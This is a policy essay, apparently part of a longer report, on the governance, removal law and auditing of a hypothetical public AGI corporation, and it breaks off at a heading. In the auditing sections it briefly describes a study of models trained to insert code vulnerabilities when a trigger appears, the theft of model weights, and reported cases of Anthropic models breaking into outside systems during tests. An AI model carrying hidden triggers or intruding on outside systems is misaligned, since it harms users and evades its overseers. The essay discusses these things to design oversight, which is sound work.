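An AGI corporation that only builds models and sells access to them could argue that it has no executive power. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives rulemaking, enforcement and adjudication as examples of executive power. The corporation would make no rules for the public, prosecute nobody and decide no legal disputes. Its customers would choose to sign contracts, and if one of them misused a model, the corporation would close the account as any company would.

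The opposing argument is that a wholly owned AGI corporation differs from the Court's own examples, Georgetown University and the florists' society. The government owns neither institution, and presidents do not choose their leaders. The corporation would manage federal property worth tens of billions of dollars and carry out a mission set by Congress. The Court also did not say that acting against private parties is the only way to exercise executive power, and it expressly declined to define the limits.

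Earlier cases also suggest that leaders of bodies without regulatory power can be removed. *Myers v. United States* (1926), on which *Slaughter* relies heavily, upheld the President's right to fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whose office provided a service to the public. In 2025 a federal appeals court let Trump's removal of directors of the US Institute of Peace take effect during their lawsuit. Congress had set up the institute as an independent non-profit corporation that regulated nobody, but the judges thought it probably exercised executive power through its work abroad.

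The argument for presidential control therefore looks somewhat stronger if the government wholly owns the corporation, although no court has decided the question for a body that mainly sells a service. The TVA would have an especially weak claim to independence because it can take private land for its projects. An AGI corporation might want the same power for data centres and power lines, but it would then plainly be acting against private parties. Its charter could avoid this by letting another agency acquire the land.

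If the corporation decided which private labs could train large models, or fined those that broke its safety standards, it would be doing what the FTC does, and the president could almost certainly remove its board members at will. That is another reason to keep the lab and the regulator separate.

The effect of defence work on directors' protection from removal depends on what the corporation does. Selling the Defense Department the same office assistant that the corporation sells to hospitals would change little. But if its staff chose military targets or ran cyber operations, they would be exercising the President's powers as commander in chief, and a court would be very unlikely to let Congress protect the directors. That is another reason to keep classified operations inside the department.

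The charter should include for-cause removal protection in case courts uphold it, and drafters can improve those odds by keeping the corporation's powers narrow. But the rest of the board's design should work even if the President can fire every director he appoints.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

Congress could also try to make the board legally private. It did this in 1967 with the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. Congress declared in the statute that the CPB was not a government agency and placed it under the District of Columbia's nonprofit corporation law. But the President appointed all its directors with the Senate's consent.

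In April 2025 Trump dismissed three of the CPB's five sitting directors by email. The CPB sued, arguing that he had no power over the board of a private body. It also changed its bylaws so that nobody, including the President, could remove a director without the votes of two-thirds of the others. In June a federal judge refused to block the dismissals, finding that the CPB had not shown it was likely to win. The three directors kept serving, and in July the Justice Department sued to remove them.

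Congress made much of the dispute irrelevant that month by cancelling $1.1 billion of the CPB's funding. The corporation announced in August that it would close, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it.

Private-law status helped the directors keep their seats for a few months, but they never obtained a ruling that would protect another board. An AGI corporation with its own revenue would be less vulnerable to a funding cut, and its charter could include the two-thirds rule from the start. But if the President appointed all of its directors, a court would probably treat the corporation as part of the government whatever its charter said, as the Supreme Court treated Amtrak in *Lebron*. Whether the President could remove the directors would then depend again on whether the corporation exercised executive power.

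### How quickly terms expire

A President can gain a majority without firing anyone, by replacing directors whose terms end. On a nine-seat board, a majority is five seats. If terms last T years and are evenly staggered, 9/T terms end each year, or 36/T in a four-year presidency.

| Length of term | Terms ending in four years | Years until five terms have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (TVA) | 7.2 | 2.8 |
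| 7 years (Postal Service) | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 9 years | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 14 years (Federal Reserve) | 2.6 | 7.8 |

The table applies each term length to a nine-seat board, though the Federal Reserve's board has only seven seats. With five-year terms, about seven seats open during one presidential term, and the President can appoint a majority before the end of the third year. With seven-year terms, about five seats open, but the fifth opens only weeks before the next inauguration, so a delay in Senate confirmation could easily prevent the President from appointing a majority.

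The share of a board that a President can fill depends on the length of members' terms and hardly at all on the number of seats. If terms are evenly staggered and last T years, a President fills 4/T of the seats in one four-year term, which is less than half when T is greater than eight. Congress roughly followed this logic in 1970, when it gave nine postal governors nine-year terms, with one ending each year. It shortened the terms to seven years in 2006. To keep a two-term President from appointing a majority, terms would have to be longer than sixteen years.

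These figures assume that the President starts with no allies on the board and that nobody leaves early. A President who inherited three friendly directors from a predecessor of the same party would need only two more. Under nine-year terms, that would take about two years.

Long terms also risk leaving the board with outdated knowledge of AI. A director appointed today for nine years would serve until late 2035, and someone who understands today's models well may know little about the ones the lab is building by then. Nine-year terms are probably still worthwhile, ideally with a ban on reappointment so that directors have no reason to please the President near the end of their terms.

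But terms restrain the President much less if he can fire directors at will. As the Court noted in *Cook*, a term without removal protection only caps an officer's time in office. Firings and inherited vacancies gave Trump's appointees a majority of the filled seats at the TVA within about a year of his inauguration. On a full board, expiring terms alone would have taken more than twice as long to produce a majority. Long terms would still restrain a President unwilling to take the political risk of mass firings.

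### Quorums and supermajorities

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out several tools that Congress still has, including a quorum rule. If a President fires directors to gain control, the board loses its power to act until the Senate confirms replacements, which gives the Senate some bargaining power. The Supreme Court enforced such a rule in 2010, when it held that the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board could not legally act for it, although they had already decided nearly 600 cases.

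With a high quorum, a President can paralyse the corporation by firing a few directors, as Trump did at the TVA. A lower quorum makes this less likely but makes the board easier to capture. If the quorum were a majority of the directors in office, a President could fire six of nine and let two of the remaining three run the lab.

An AGI charter could set different quorums for different decisions. Three directors might be enough to pay staff, serve customers, fix security problems or halt a training run. Starting a larger training run, releasing model weights or dismissing the chief executive would require many more directors. The lab could then operate safely for months without a full board, but it could not become more powerful.

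Congress could also require a supermajority for major decisions, such as starting a new training run. The threshold should be a share of all seats rather than of the directors present, so that a President could not reach it by firing his opponents. Suppose major decisions need six votes on a nine-seat board where one party can hold at most five seats. The President's five allies would need at least one other vote. If he fired the other four directors, his allies would still have a quorum of five for routine business, but they could not approve a new training run.

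Requiring supermajorities would slow the lab down and let a few directors block a good decision until they got something in return. The Congressional Research Service warns that rules like these can significantly reduce an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all. The charter should therefore require a supermajority only for decisions that would make the lab more dangerous. Stopping a training run should take fewer votes than starting one, perhaps only four of nine.

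### Party balance and Senate consent

A limit of five directors from one party could help a supermajority rule work, but it is unlikely to achieve much on its own. It does not require the President to fill the other four seats. The FTC has a similar limit, and it carried on with only Republicans after Trump fired its two Democrats. A President can also choose an independent who agrees with him or a member of the other party who has fallen out with it. Party labels reveal little about a director's views on AI, since disagreements over safety and nationalisation often cut across party lines.

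Requiring Senate consent has more effect, because the President generally cannot put temporary appointees on a government corporation's board. The Vacancies Act, which lets acting officials fill many senior posts, excludes members of these boards. The President can make appointments while the Senate is in recess, but the Senate can usually prevent this by holding brief sessions every few days.

The main drawback is delay. Trump first nominated Beaman to the TVA board in July 2025, and the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2025) held a hearing that December. Eleven months later Beaman was still awaiting confirmation, and WIVK-FM reported that the committee had scheduled no hearing on his new nomination. A Senate hostile to the project could leave every seat empty. The charter could reduce vacancies by letting directors stay until their successors take office, though this would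 not protect them from being fired.

Senate consent is also a useful check only if senators scrutinize the nominees. Four TVA nominees gave money to Senator Blackburn and other Republican politicians during their confirmations, according to *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies* (Bose, 2026). An AGI charter could bar nominees from donating to senators for a year before nomination and throughout confirmation, although a ban might face a free-speech challenge. It could also require some directors to have experience in machine learning or security, which would at least make it harder to fill the board with donors.

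### A chief executive chosen by the board

If the board picks the chief executive, as at the TVA and the Postal Service, a President who wants a different one has to persuade the directors or replace them. In 2020 Trump could remove the TVA's chairman but not its chief executive, Jeff Lyash. This arrangement might not survive a legal challenge, because the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left open whether the President can directly remove officials whom an agency's leaders appoint.

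The charter should avoid protecting both the directors and the chief executive from removal without cause. In 2010, the Supreme Court struck down a similar double layer of protection for an accounting regulator. It would be safer to let the board dismiss the chief executive for any reason, but only with six votes and a published explanation.

This tool can also leave a chief executive with too much power, because nobody may be able to remove a reckless one if the board loses its quorum. The charter could let a small group of remaining directors suspend the chief executive for 90 days, during which a deputy chosen in advance by the full board would take over. The President would then gain little by emptying the board, since he could not choose the chief executive's replacement.

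### Seats the President does not fill

The President cannot fire private directors who hold no federal office and whom he did not appoint. Private shareholders chose 80 percent of the Second Bank's directors, and Comsat's shareholders elected the same proportion of its board. Either board could have kept working if the President had dismissed all of his appointees.

A majority of elected seats would make an AGI corporation more independent, but it would probably make the corporation private under *Lebron*, in which case its users would lose their constitutional protections. A minority of elected seats could work better. Suppose the President appointed five of the nine directors and outside groups elected the other four. The corporation would still count as part of the government, because the President would choose a majority of the board. But if major decisions took six votes, his appointees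 would need the support of at least one director he could not fire.

Letting shareholders elect some of the directors has two serious weaknesses. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes, and election by shareholders does not qualify. The elected seats would be safe only if the corporation really had no governmental authority, so a court might strike them down for the same reason it struck down for-cause protection. They would also give whoever elected them a veto, which private investors might use to block costly safety work.

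The electors can be groups other than investors, and a wholly owned corporation would have no investors. The charter could give seats to research universities, state governors or large customers such as hospital systems. Each group has its own interests, and customers would probably push for low prices, but a President would find it difficult to win over all of them.

### A fallback clause

The charter should state which of the board's powers end if a court strikes down the directors' protection from removal. Without such a clause, judges would probably strike down only the protection and leave the President in control of every power that Congress had given to an independent board.

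Congress has included a fallback in a law before. Its 1985 deficit reduction law gave the Comptroller General, who answers to Congress, a role in ordering spending cuts. Congress knew this might be unconstitutional, so it included an alternative procedure, which took effect when the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986).

The clause should cover the powers Congress would not have given to a board under the President's control. These probably include training models above a set size, signing new defence contracts and spending receipts on expansion without an annual appropriation. The corporation should still be able to serve its customers, pay its lenders, protect the model weights and continue safety research. Congress would have to pass a new law to restore the powers covered by the clause. This would reverse the problem Gorsuch described,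 because a President who wanted those powers would have to bargain with Congress for them.

A clause that took effect only after a court ruling could come too late. In Slaughter's case, the final decision came fifteen months after the dismissal. Congress could instead have the clause suspend the powers as soon as the President fired a director without cause, but a court might see this as an unconstitutional penalty for using his removal power.

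A rule that applied regardless of why a seat became vacant would be safer. For example, the powers could pause whenever fewer than six directors had served for at least a year. With nine-year terms and one new director each year, the board would normally have eight directors with that much service, so ordinary turnover would rarely trigger the pause. A President who replaced four or more directors at once would have to wait up to a year before the new board could train a larger model.

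The waiting period would also give a President who disliked the project an easy way to halt it. Supporters of a fast national programme would reasonably object that China would not pause while the US government argued about a board. But the President could already halt much of the work by firing enough directors to break the quorum. Because the technology is so dangerous, stopping the lab for a year would do less harm than letting a President capture it.

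The clause would fail if a captured board ignored it and kept training, so someone outside the President's control must be able to enforce it. The charter could let states, lenders and the corporation's employees sue, and could void any contract for a prohibited training run. Cloud providers and chip suppliers would then have a financial reason to check whether the board still had the power to sign such contracts.

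## Auditing the money and the models

States, lenders and employees could sue to stop a prohibited training run only if they knew about it. Most of the evidence would be inside the corporation, so the charter has to give outsiders a right to look for it. The audit rules for existing government corporations mainly cover finances, and for fifteen years even the financial rules were loose.

### How audits became looser

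According to GAO, Congress passed the Control Act after a two-year Senate study concluded that nobody had effective overall control of government corporations. GAO then audited the listed corporations' accounts every year. In 1975 Congress reduced this to at least one audit every three years for wholly owned corporations. The Congressional Research Service notes that GAO had asked for the change, so the corporations may have done little to bring it about.

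Congress restored yearly audits in 1990, again on GAO's advice, but assigned them to each corporation's inspector general or an outside firm that the inspector general chooses. If a corporation has no inspector general, its head picks the auditor, which is a bad arrangement for any public body and would be worse for an AGI lab. GAO can still review these audits, and it can do its own at the corporation's expense.

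The White House lost its specialists over roughly the same period. The Bureau of the Budget, as the President's budget office was then called, had helped get the Control Act passed and had set up a separate unit to oversee the corporations and advise on new ones. The unit shrank during the 1960s, and little of it was left by some point in the 1970s. The budget office now assigns each corporation to the branch that handles its policy area, so an official who reviews the TVA may be an expert on energy who knows very little about corporate charters.

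Congress also divides oversight of government corporations by subject, and it seldom looks closely at them. Its committees would be unlikely to ignore an AGI corporation, but half a dozen might each claim part of it, with none responsible for the whole. The charter should name one lead committee in each chamber.

GAO's 1995 survey of 22 corporations shows that the rules had become uneven. Nineteen said they were subject to the Control Act, 17 to the inspector general law and 17 to the freedom of information law. But 16 reported full or partial exemption from the law that requires agency heads to evaluate their internal controls, the procedures that protect resources from loss and misuse. GAO did not verify the answers. An AGI lab's internal controls would include the protections around its model weights, so Congress should not grant the lab that exemption.

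### Who checks the TVA, the Postal Service and Comsat

The TVA's board sets its electricity rates without approval from any state commission or federal regulator, and courts have generally refused to review its decisions. In August 2024, the board raised base rates by 5.25 percent. The TVA files financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission much as a listed company does, so investors can follow its finances. The TVA's act also directs it to keep rates as low as feasible, but a household that thinks its bill is too high has no regulator to appeal to.

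The board has similar freedom over power plants. In February 2026 it unanimously reversed plans to retire two coal plants, Kingston and Cumberland. Barnes, citing TVA records, reports that keeping them open will require about $1.37 billion of investment. The public had 30 days to comment on the TVA's new 25-year energy plan, and the board approved it the following month.

Three bipartisan bills in Congress would make the TVA more open, according to *Keep TVA affordable and accountable to the people* by Appalachian Voices, an environmental group that supports them. The TVA Transparency Act would make the board's committees announce their meetings, post agendas in advance and publish minutes. The TVA Increased Rate of Participation Act would require public hearings on energy plans, release of the underlying data and an Office of Public Participation. The TVA Salary Transparency Act would require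 the TVA to report the salaries of its highly paid staff. These are sensible rules, and an AGI corporation could follow most of them. But as the group describes them, none of the bills would let an outsider reject a rate increase or a power plant.

The Postal Service does have an outside regulator, the Postal Regulatory Commission, whose five members are appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The Commission limits price increases for letters and other services where the Postal Service faces little competition, reviews each year whether the agency has followed the law, hears complaints and can issue subpoenas. It can advise on nationwide changes in service but cannot block them. In January 2025 it strongly criticised a plan to reorganise mail processing and slow some deliveries, but the Postal Service went ahead.

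By law, the President can remove these commissioners only for cause. It is unclear whether that protection survives *Slaughter*. The commission makes binding rules, which counts against the protection, but it mostly regulates another government body, and the Supreme Court was concerned with power over private parties. A regulator that supervised only a public AGI lab would face much the same uncertainty.

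Comsat had to justify its prices to the FCC, but the process was slow. The commission began investigating Comsat's rates in 1965 and did not order a reduction until December 1975. In AI, a ten-year inquiry would outlast several generations of models.

An AGI corporation needs a price regulator less than a power company does, as long as its customers can switch to private labs. The postal commission is still a useful example because its permanent staff know the business and can demand records. A similar staff overseeing the AGI corporation would be much more useful if they could also examine its AI models.

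### Removing an inspector general

An inspector general can work inside a corporation all year and so may notice things a visiting auditor would miss. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing only changing priorities. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

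If a President observed the notice period, an inspector general could still use the month to finish a report or brief Congress. But it gives little protection to an inspector general who has already annoyed the White House. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development a day after that office published a report criticising his freeze on foreign aid.

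The TVA's board used to appoint its inspector general, but since 2000 the President has done so with the Senate's consent. The President can also remove the inspector general after giving notice. At the Postal Service, the governors instead appoint the inspector general for seven years, and removal requires cause and the written agreement of at least seven governors. This arrangement depends on a working board. An acting official ran the office from early 2016 until late 2018, when there were few or no governors to make a permanent appointment.

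The postal arrangement looks better for an AGI corporation, but nobody knows whether a court would uphold it. Older cases held that whoever appoints an official normally has the power to remove them, and that Congress can restrict the removal of some officials whom department heads appoint. The Congressional Research Service says both principles may be in doubt after *Slaughter*.

GAO is safer from the President because it belongs to Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. The President has some influence when the post falls vacant, as it did in December 2025, because he nominates the next Comptroller General from candidates that a congressional commission recommends.

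### What a financial audit would miss

A financial auditor tests whether an organisation's accounts fairly represent its income, costs, assets and debts. The auditor compares a sample of transactions with contracts and bank records, and checks whether staff could misstate the figures without anyone noticing. At an AGI corporation, an audit could uncover an inflated chip contract or an undisclosed lease, but it would reveal very little about the models.

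The corporation's accounts would look the same whether a $2 billion training run produced a mediocre model or one that can break into power grids. American accounting rules generally treat research spending as an expense in the year it occurs, so the model's weights might appear on the balance sheet at little or no value, even if they were the most valuable and most dangerous thing the corporation owned.

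The accounts would also give an incomplete list of users. They would record paying customers but probably not the corporation's own staff, who would use the strongest models first. They would not record an official whom the chief executive had quietly given free access.

Hidden instructions are even harder to find. Someone with access to training can teach a model to behave normally until a particular cue appears. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Planting such an instruction in an existing model can cost very little, so an accountant would have no reason to notice it, even if its purpose was to help someone seize power.

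Financial auditors may be no better at detecting stolen weights. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

Accountants could help a great deal with one technical question, though, which is whether the corporation has trained a model in secret. Suppose it runs 100,000 chips all year, or 876 million chip-hours. Its logs account for 800 million hours of declared training, customer service, safety research and idle time. The missing 76 million hours are more than twice the roughly 31 million that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as bad record-keeping, but the auditor would know to ask about it.

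### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has probably come closest to auditing a leading lab. Its recent work at Anthropic ranges from reading a company document to working in the company's offices.

The document was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, is unlikely. It also covers the security of model weights and the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to be misaligned. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact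 the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

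An expert reader can check whether a lab's conclusion follows from its evidence and whether the public version is too flattering. These checks are useful, especially because a reassurance that depends on limited capabilities will stop being valid as the models improve. But the reader cannot tell from the report alone whether it is accurate. Jurkovic and colleagues could have found a hidden instruction or a stolen copy of the weights only if Anthropic had already found and recorded it.

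Careful reading can also catch simple mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report that dealt with AI automating research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but relied partly on other evidence, because it thought the report's evidence was inadequate.

Testing the model directly gives better evidence of what it can do, but showing what it cannot do is harder. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from these tests alone and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

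The closest access came later in the year, when METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025.

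The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR was at least free to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

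Private evidence can also change the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in its public report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

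An outside audit can also lead a company to check its own records more thoroughly. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR would probably not have found the fourth case if it had received only the records from the original scan.

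Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is much of a check, arguing that it has too few people and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges adds that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. A statute could fix much of this by providing funding, conflict-of-interest rules and a legal right of access.

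In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Congress cannot fix this by statute. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting standards, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent. If a charter required a certificate that a model was safe, someone would sign one, but it would be very weak evidence of safety.

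### Choosing and paying the auditors

The charter can avoid part of Cotra's problem by separating facts that auditors can verify from judgments about risk. Before each larger training run or release of weights, the inspector general would certify, among other things, that auditors had received everything they asked for, that the computing records added up and that outside security testers had completed their work. In a separate report, technical evaluators would assess capabilities and risk, explain their methods and say how uncertain they were.

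The inspector general and GAO should both have a role, because each has a weakness that the other lacks. An inspector general is part of the executive branch and can hold up a training run, but might be vulnerable to dismissal. GAO is hard for a President to influence, but a court might strike down a legal requirement that GAO approve training, as the Supreme Court did with the Comptroller General's role in *Bowsher*. GAO should therefore choose the technical evaluators and report their findings to Congress, but not decide whether the run goes ahead.

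An outside accounting firm could continue to audit the corporation's finances. GAO would need to hire specialists on contract to audit the models, since federal pay limits apply to its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. For a wholly owned government corporation, the larger risk is that evaluators own shares in its private competitors or suppliers, so the ban should cover those too.

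The corporation should pay for the audits through a fixed charge that neither its managers nor the White House can reduce. In October 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports all federal inspectors general. A 0.25% charge on the hypothetical corporation's $40 billion computing budget would raise $100 million a year. That could pay 200 specialists $500,000 each, or fewer specialists and the computing they need for tests, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic.

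### Records and access to the models

Auditors should start with a complete index of the corporation's training runs, tests, model versions and logs, and choose for themselves what to examine. They should also draw random samples, because even honest managers may overlook relevant files, as happened at Anthropic. They should have access to training data, incident reports, security logs and the names of everyone who can reach the weights.

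They would also need to run the models, including versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal could hide an ability. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has warned that evaluators can miss a great deal if they ignore the software around a model, because better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that reproducing a test may also require access to the model's weights.

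The charter should let auditors study the model weights on the corporation's own secured computers but not take copies, because each extra copy could be stolen. A separate team should try to steal the weights, with the inspector general's permission and without warning the security staff. This is a more direct test than reading the security policy, but even if the team fails, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed.

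Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers receive. They could compute a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number, and compare it at random times with the fingerprint of the version in use. A match would rule out a later substitution, but not a hidden instruction that was already in the model when testing began. To find one, auditors would have to search the training data, test for suspicious cues and interview the people who had access, and they could still miss it.

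Employees will sometimes know where auditors should look, so the charter's whistleblower protections should cover anything employees tell them, including classified information if the auditor has clearance.

### Getting secret findings to Congress

Auditors should write a full report for Congress and a public version that omits only findings too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for stealing the weights. The full report should go to every member of the two lead committees and the intelligence committees, and to cleared technical staff. If only a few leaders were told, as happened with the Manhattan Project, everyone else could too easily assume that someone was overseeing the project.

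The corporation should be able to request redactions but not decide whether they are made. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides whether information falls into one. GAO could rule on the AGI corporation's claims of commercial secrecy, with a quick appeal to a judge. The executive branch would still control classified information, and Congress would find it hard to take that power away. Congress could, however, require the full report to include every classified passage.

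The public version should follow METR's practice of saying where information is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. It should also express no more confidence than the secret version. If the auditors privately think a model may have crossed a warning threshold, they should not publicly imply that it is well below.

An annual report would be too slow for urgent findings. Auditors should tell the board and the committees within 24 hours if they discover that someone has stolen the weights or that a model has acted against its operators. They could issue routine reports twice a year and before each larger training run.

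### Dismissal and refusal

The board should appoint the inspector general for a fixed seven-year term. Removing the inspector general should require six of nine board votes, written reasons and 30 days' notice to Congress, and the inspector general should keep access to records during those 30 days. The President might claim the power to dismiss the inspector general directly, and the courts might agree. The charter should therefore name the deputy as the automatic replacement. It should also bar an acting inspector general from certifying a larger training run, so that a dismissal would delay the project's most dangerous work.

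This gives a hostile President one more way to stall the lab. The inspector general could also hold up a run for months by repeatedly asking for more records. The charter should set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for the certificate and let the board ask a federal court to rule on an unreasonable refusal. Only GAO should be able to dismiss its evaluators, so that neither the board nor the President could cancel their contracts over an unwelcome report.

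The corporation might also refuse to hand over records. Existing law gives GAO a right to agency records and lets it sue for them, but only after a procedure that takes about 40 days. GAO has seldom used this procedure. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for the records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General lacked standing. Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017. The law still exempts records about foreign intelligence activities, and the President or his budget director can block access to some other records.

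A shorter process would suit AI better. The corporation would have five working days to provide a record or explain its refusal in writing to the auditors, the board and the lead committees. If it had not provided the record after fifteen days, its permission to start larger training runs or release weights would lapse until it did. The inspector general would record the lapse, and GAO could sue for the record in the meantime.

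An audit may need to be delayed briefly, for example if it would expose an undercover investigation of a suspected spy. The Secretary of Defense can stop an audit by the department's inspector general on national security grounds but must explain the decision to Congress within 30 days. An AGI charter should limit any delay to two weeks and require that the committees be told the reasons on the first day. During the delay, the corporation could keep serving its customers and repairing its security but could not train a larger model.

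## Holding the corporation to its purpose and planning its end

Mission drift is the gradual replacement of a body's chartered purpose by other aims. It seldom involves a crime or a false account, so even thorough auditors might find nothing wrong at an AGI corporation that had stopped doing what Congress created it to do. A corporation may drift because it depends on paying customers, because local or industry allies gain control of part of its programme, because its statutory duties conflict, or because its managers want it to grow. Some drift is sensible, since a corporation that has finished its original task ought to change or close. The charter should ensure that Congress decides which.

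### The TVA's paying customers

The TVA grew out of a munitions project at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, where the government built nitrate plants and began a dam during the First World War. Colignon's *Power Plays* traces its growth from there into the country's largest electric utility. The 1933 act also gave it duties in navigation, flood control, reforestation, farming and the general development of the valley.

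Congress ranked some of these purposes in a 1935 amendment, which directs the board to run its dams primarily for navigation and flood control, and to generate electricity only as far as those aims allow. The TVA still follows this rule, for example by lowering its reservoirs before the flood season. But the ranking covers only the dams, and the TVA went on to build coal plants and reactors. By the mid-1950s, coal supplied most of its power, and about half of its output went to the Atomic Energy Commission, which used much of it to enrich uranium.

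The Tennessee Valley Authority had customers for its electricity but not for its reforestation work. After 1959, power sales paid for more power plants, while the other programmes still depended on appropriations, which Congress ended in the late 1990s. The shift towards power was mostly reasonable. Few farms in the valley had electricity in 1933, and cheap power probably did more for them than a regional plan would have. Congress also approved the main steps. But nobody took much responsibility for the rest of the original programme.

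At an AGI corporation, safety research would be in the same position as reforestation. Customers pay for a more capable assistant, and the revenue would buy chips to improve it further. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

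Military customers could have a similar effect, since the Defense Department buys in bulk and can pay more than most customers. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024 and won a defence contract worth up to $200 million the following year. An AGI corporation would lose its budget exemptions once federal agencies supplied half of its income, but its research could shift towards weapons and surveillance well before then. A separate limit on defence sales, perhaps a quarter of income over any two years, would force an earlier vote in Congress.

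### Selznick's study of the TVA's allies

The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the TVA in the early 1940s and found that it had handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers (*TVA and the Grass Roots*, 1949). The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. These allies defended the TVA in the valley and in Washington, and in return gained a large say over its farm policy.

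The TVA's agricultural staff came to share the allies' views. They opposed other New Deal agencies that worked with poor farmers and on soil conservation. They also got the TVA to stop buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs, which it had meant to keep for public use. Selznick called this process cooptation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to head off threats to its survival.

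The TVA faced real threats from private power companies, which fought it in court for much of the 1930s, and it might have lost its power programme without local allies. The bargain was therefore defensible for the TVA, but it was a failure for the tenant farmers who got little from it. Colignon's later account of the same history puts more weight on New Deal politics and the manoeuvres of a network of policymakers. If he is right, this kind of drift is partly the result of particular people's choices, and a charter has a better chance of preventing it.

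Selznick's findings count against letting universities, governors or hospital systems elect some of an AGI board's directors as a way to protect the board from the President. These groups would be useful allies, but a director elected by governors might push for a data centre in one of their states, and a director elected by universities might steer research money to campuses. The charter should bar these directors from voting on contracts, grants or building sites that would benefit the group that elected them. It should also bar the corporation from letting any outside group decide who gets access to its models.

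Suppliers could capture the lab without holding any board seats. If one company provided most of the lab's chips, that company's engineers would know more about the lab's plans than most directors and would have a strong incentive to recommend a larger training run.

### The Postal Service's conflicting duties

The 1970 postal act requires the Postal Service to serve rural areas and small towns where post offices do not cover their costs, and it forbids closing a small post office solely because it runs at a deficit. The act also required postage to roughly cover the service's costs, until Congress replaced that rule with limits on price increases in 2006. The service could meet both duties only while mail volume was growing.

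The failure here lay in the statute, not in managers abandoning their mission. Congress set two duties and never said which should take priority, so managers had to choose between them. They did so through delivery targets and unpaid bills, which few voters follow.

An AGI charter could easily contain worse conflicts. Congress might tell the lab to serve every American and break even, or to publish its research and keep its methods from China. The most dangerous pair would be a duty to lead the world in AI and a duty to develop it safely. The two would usually be compatible, but if a rival released a stronger model while the lab's own was still failing safety tests, the chief executive would have to violate one duty and could cite the other as an excuse.

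### Comsat's basketball team

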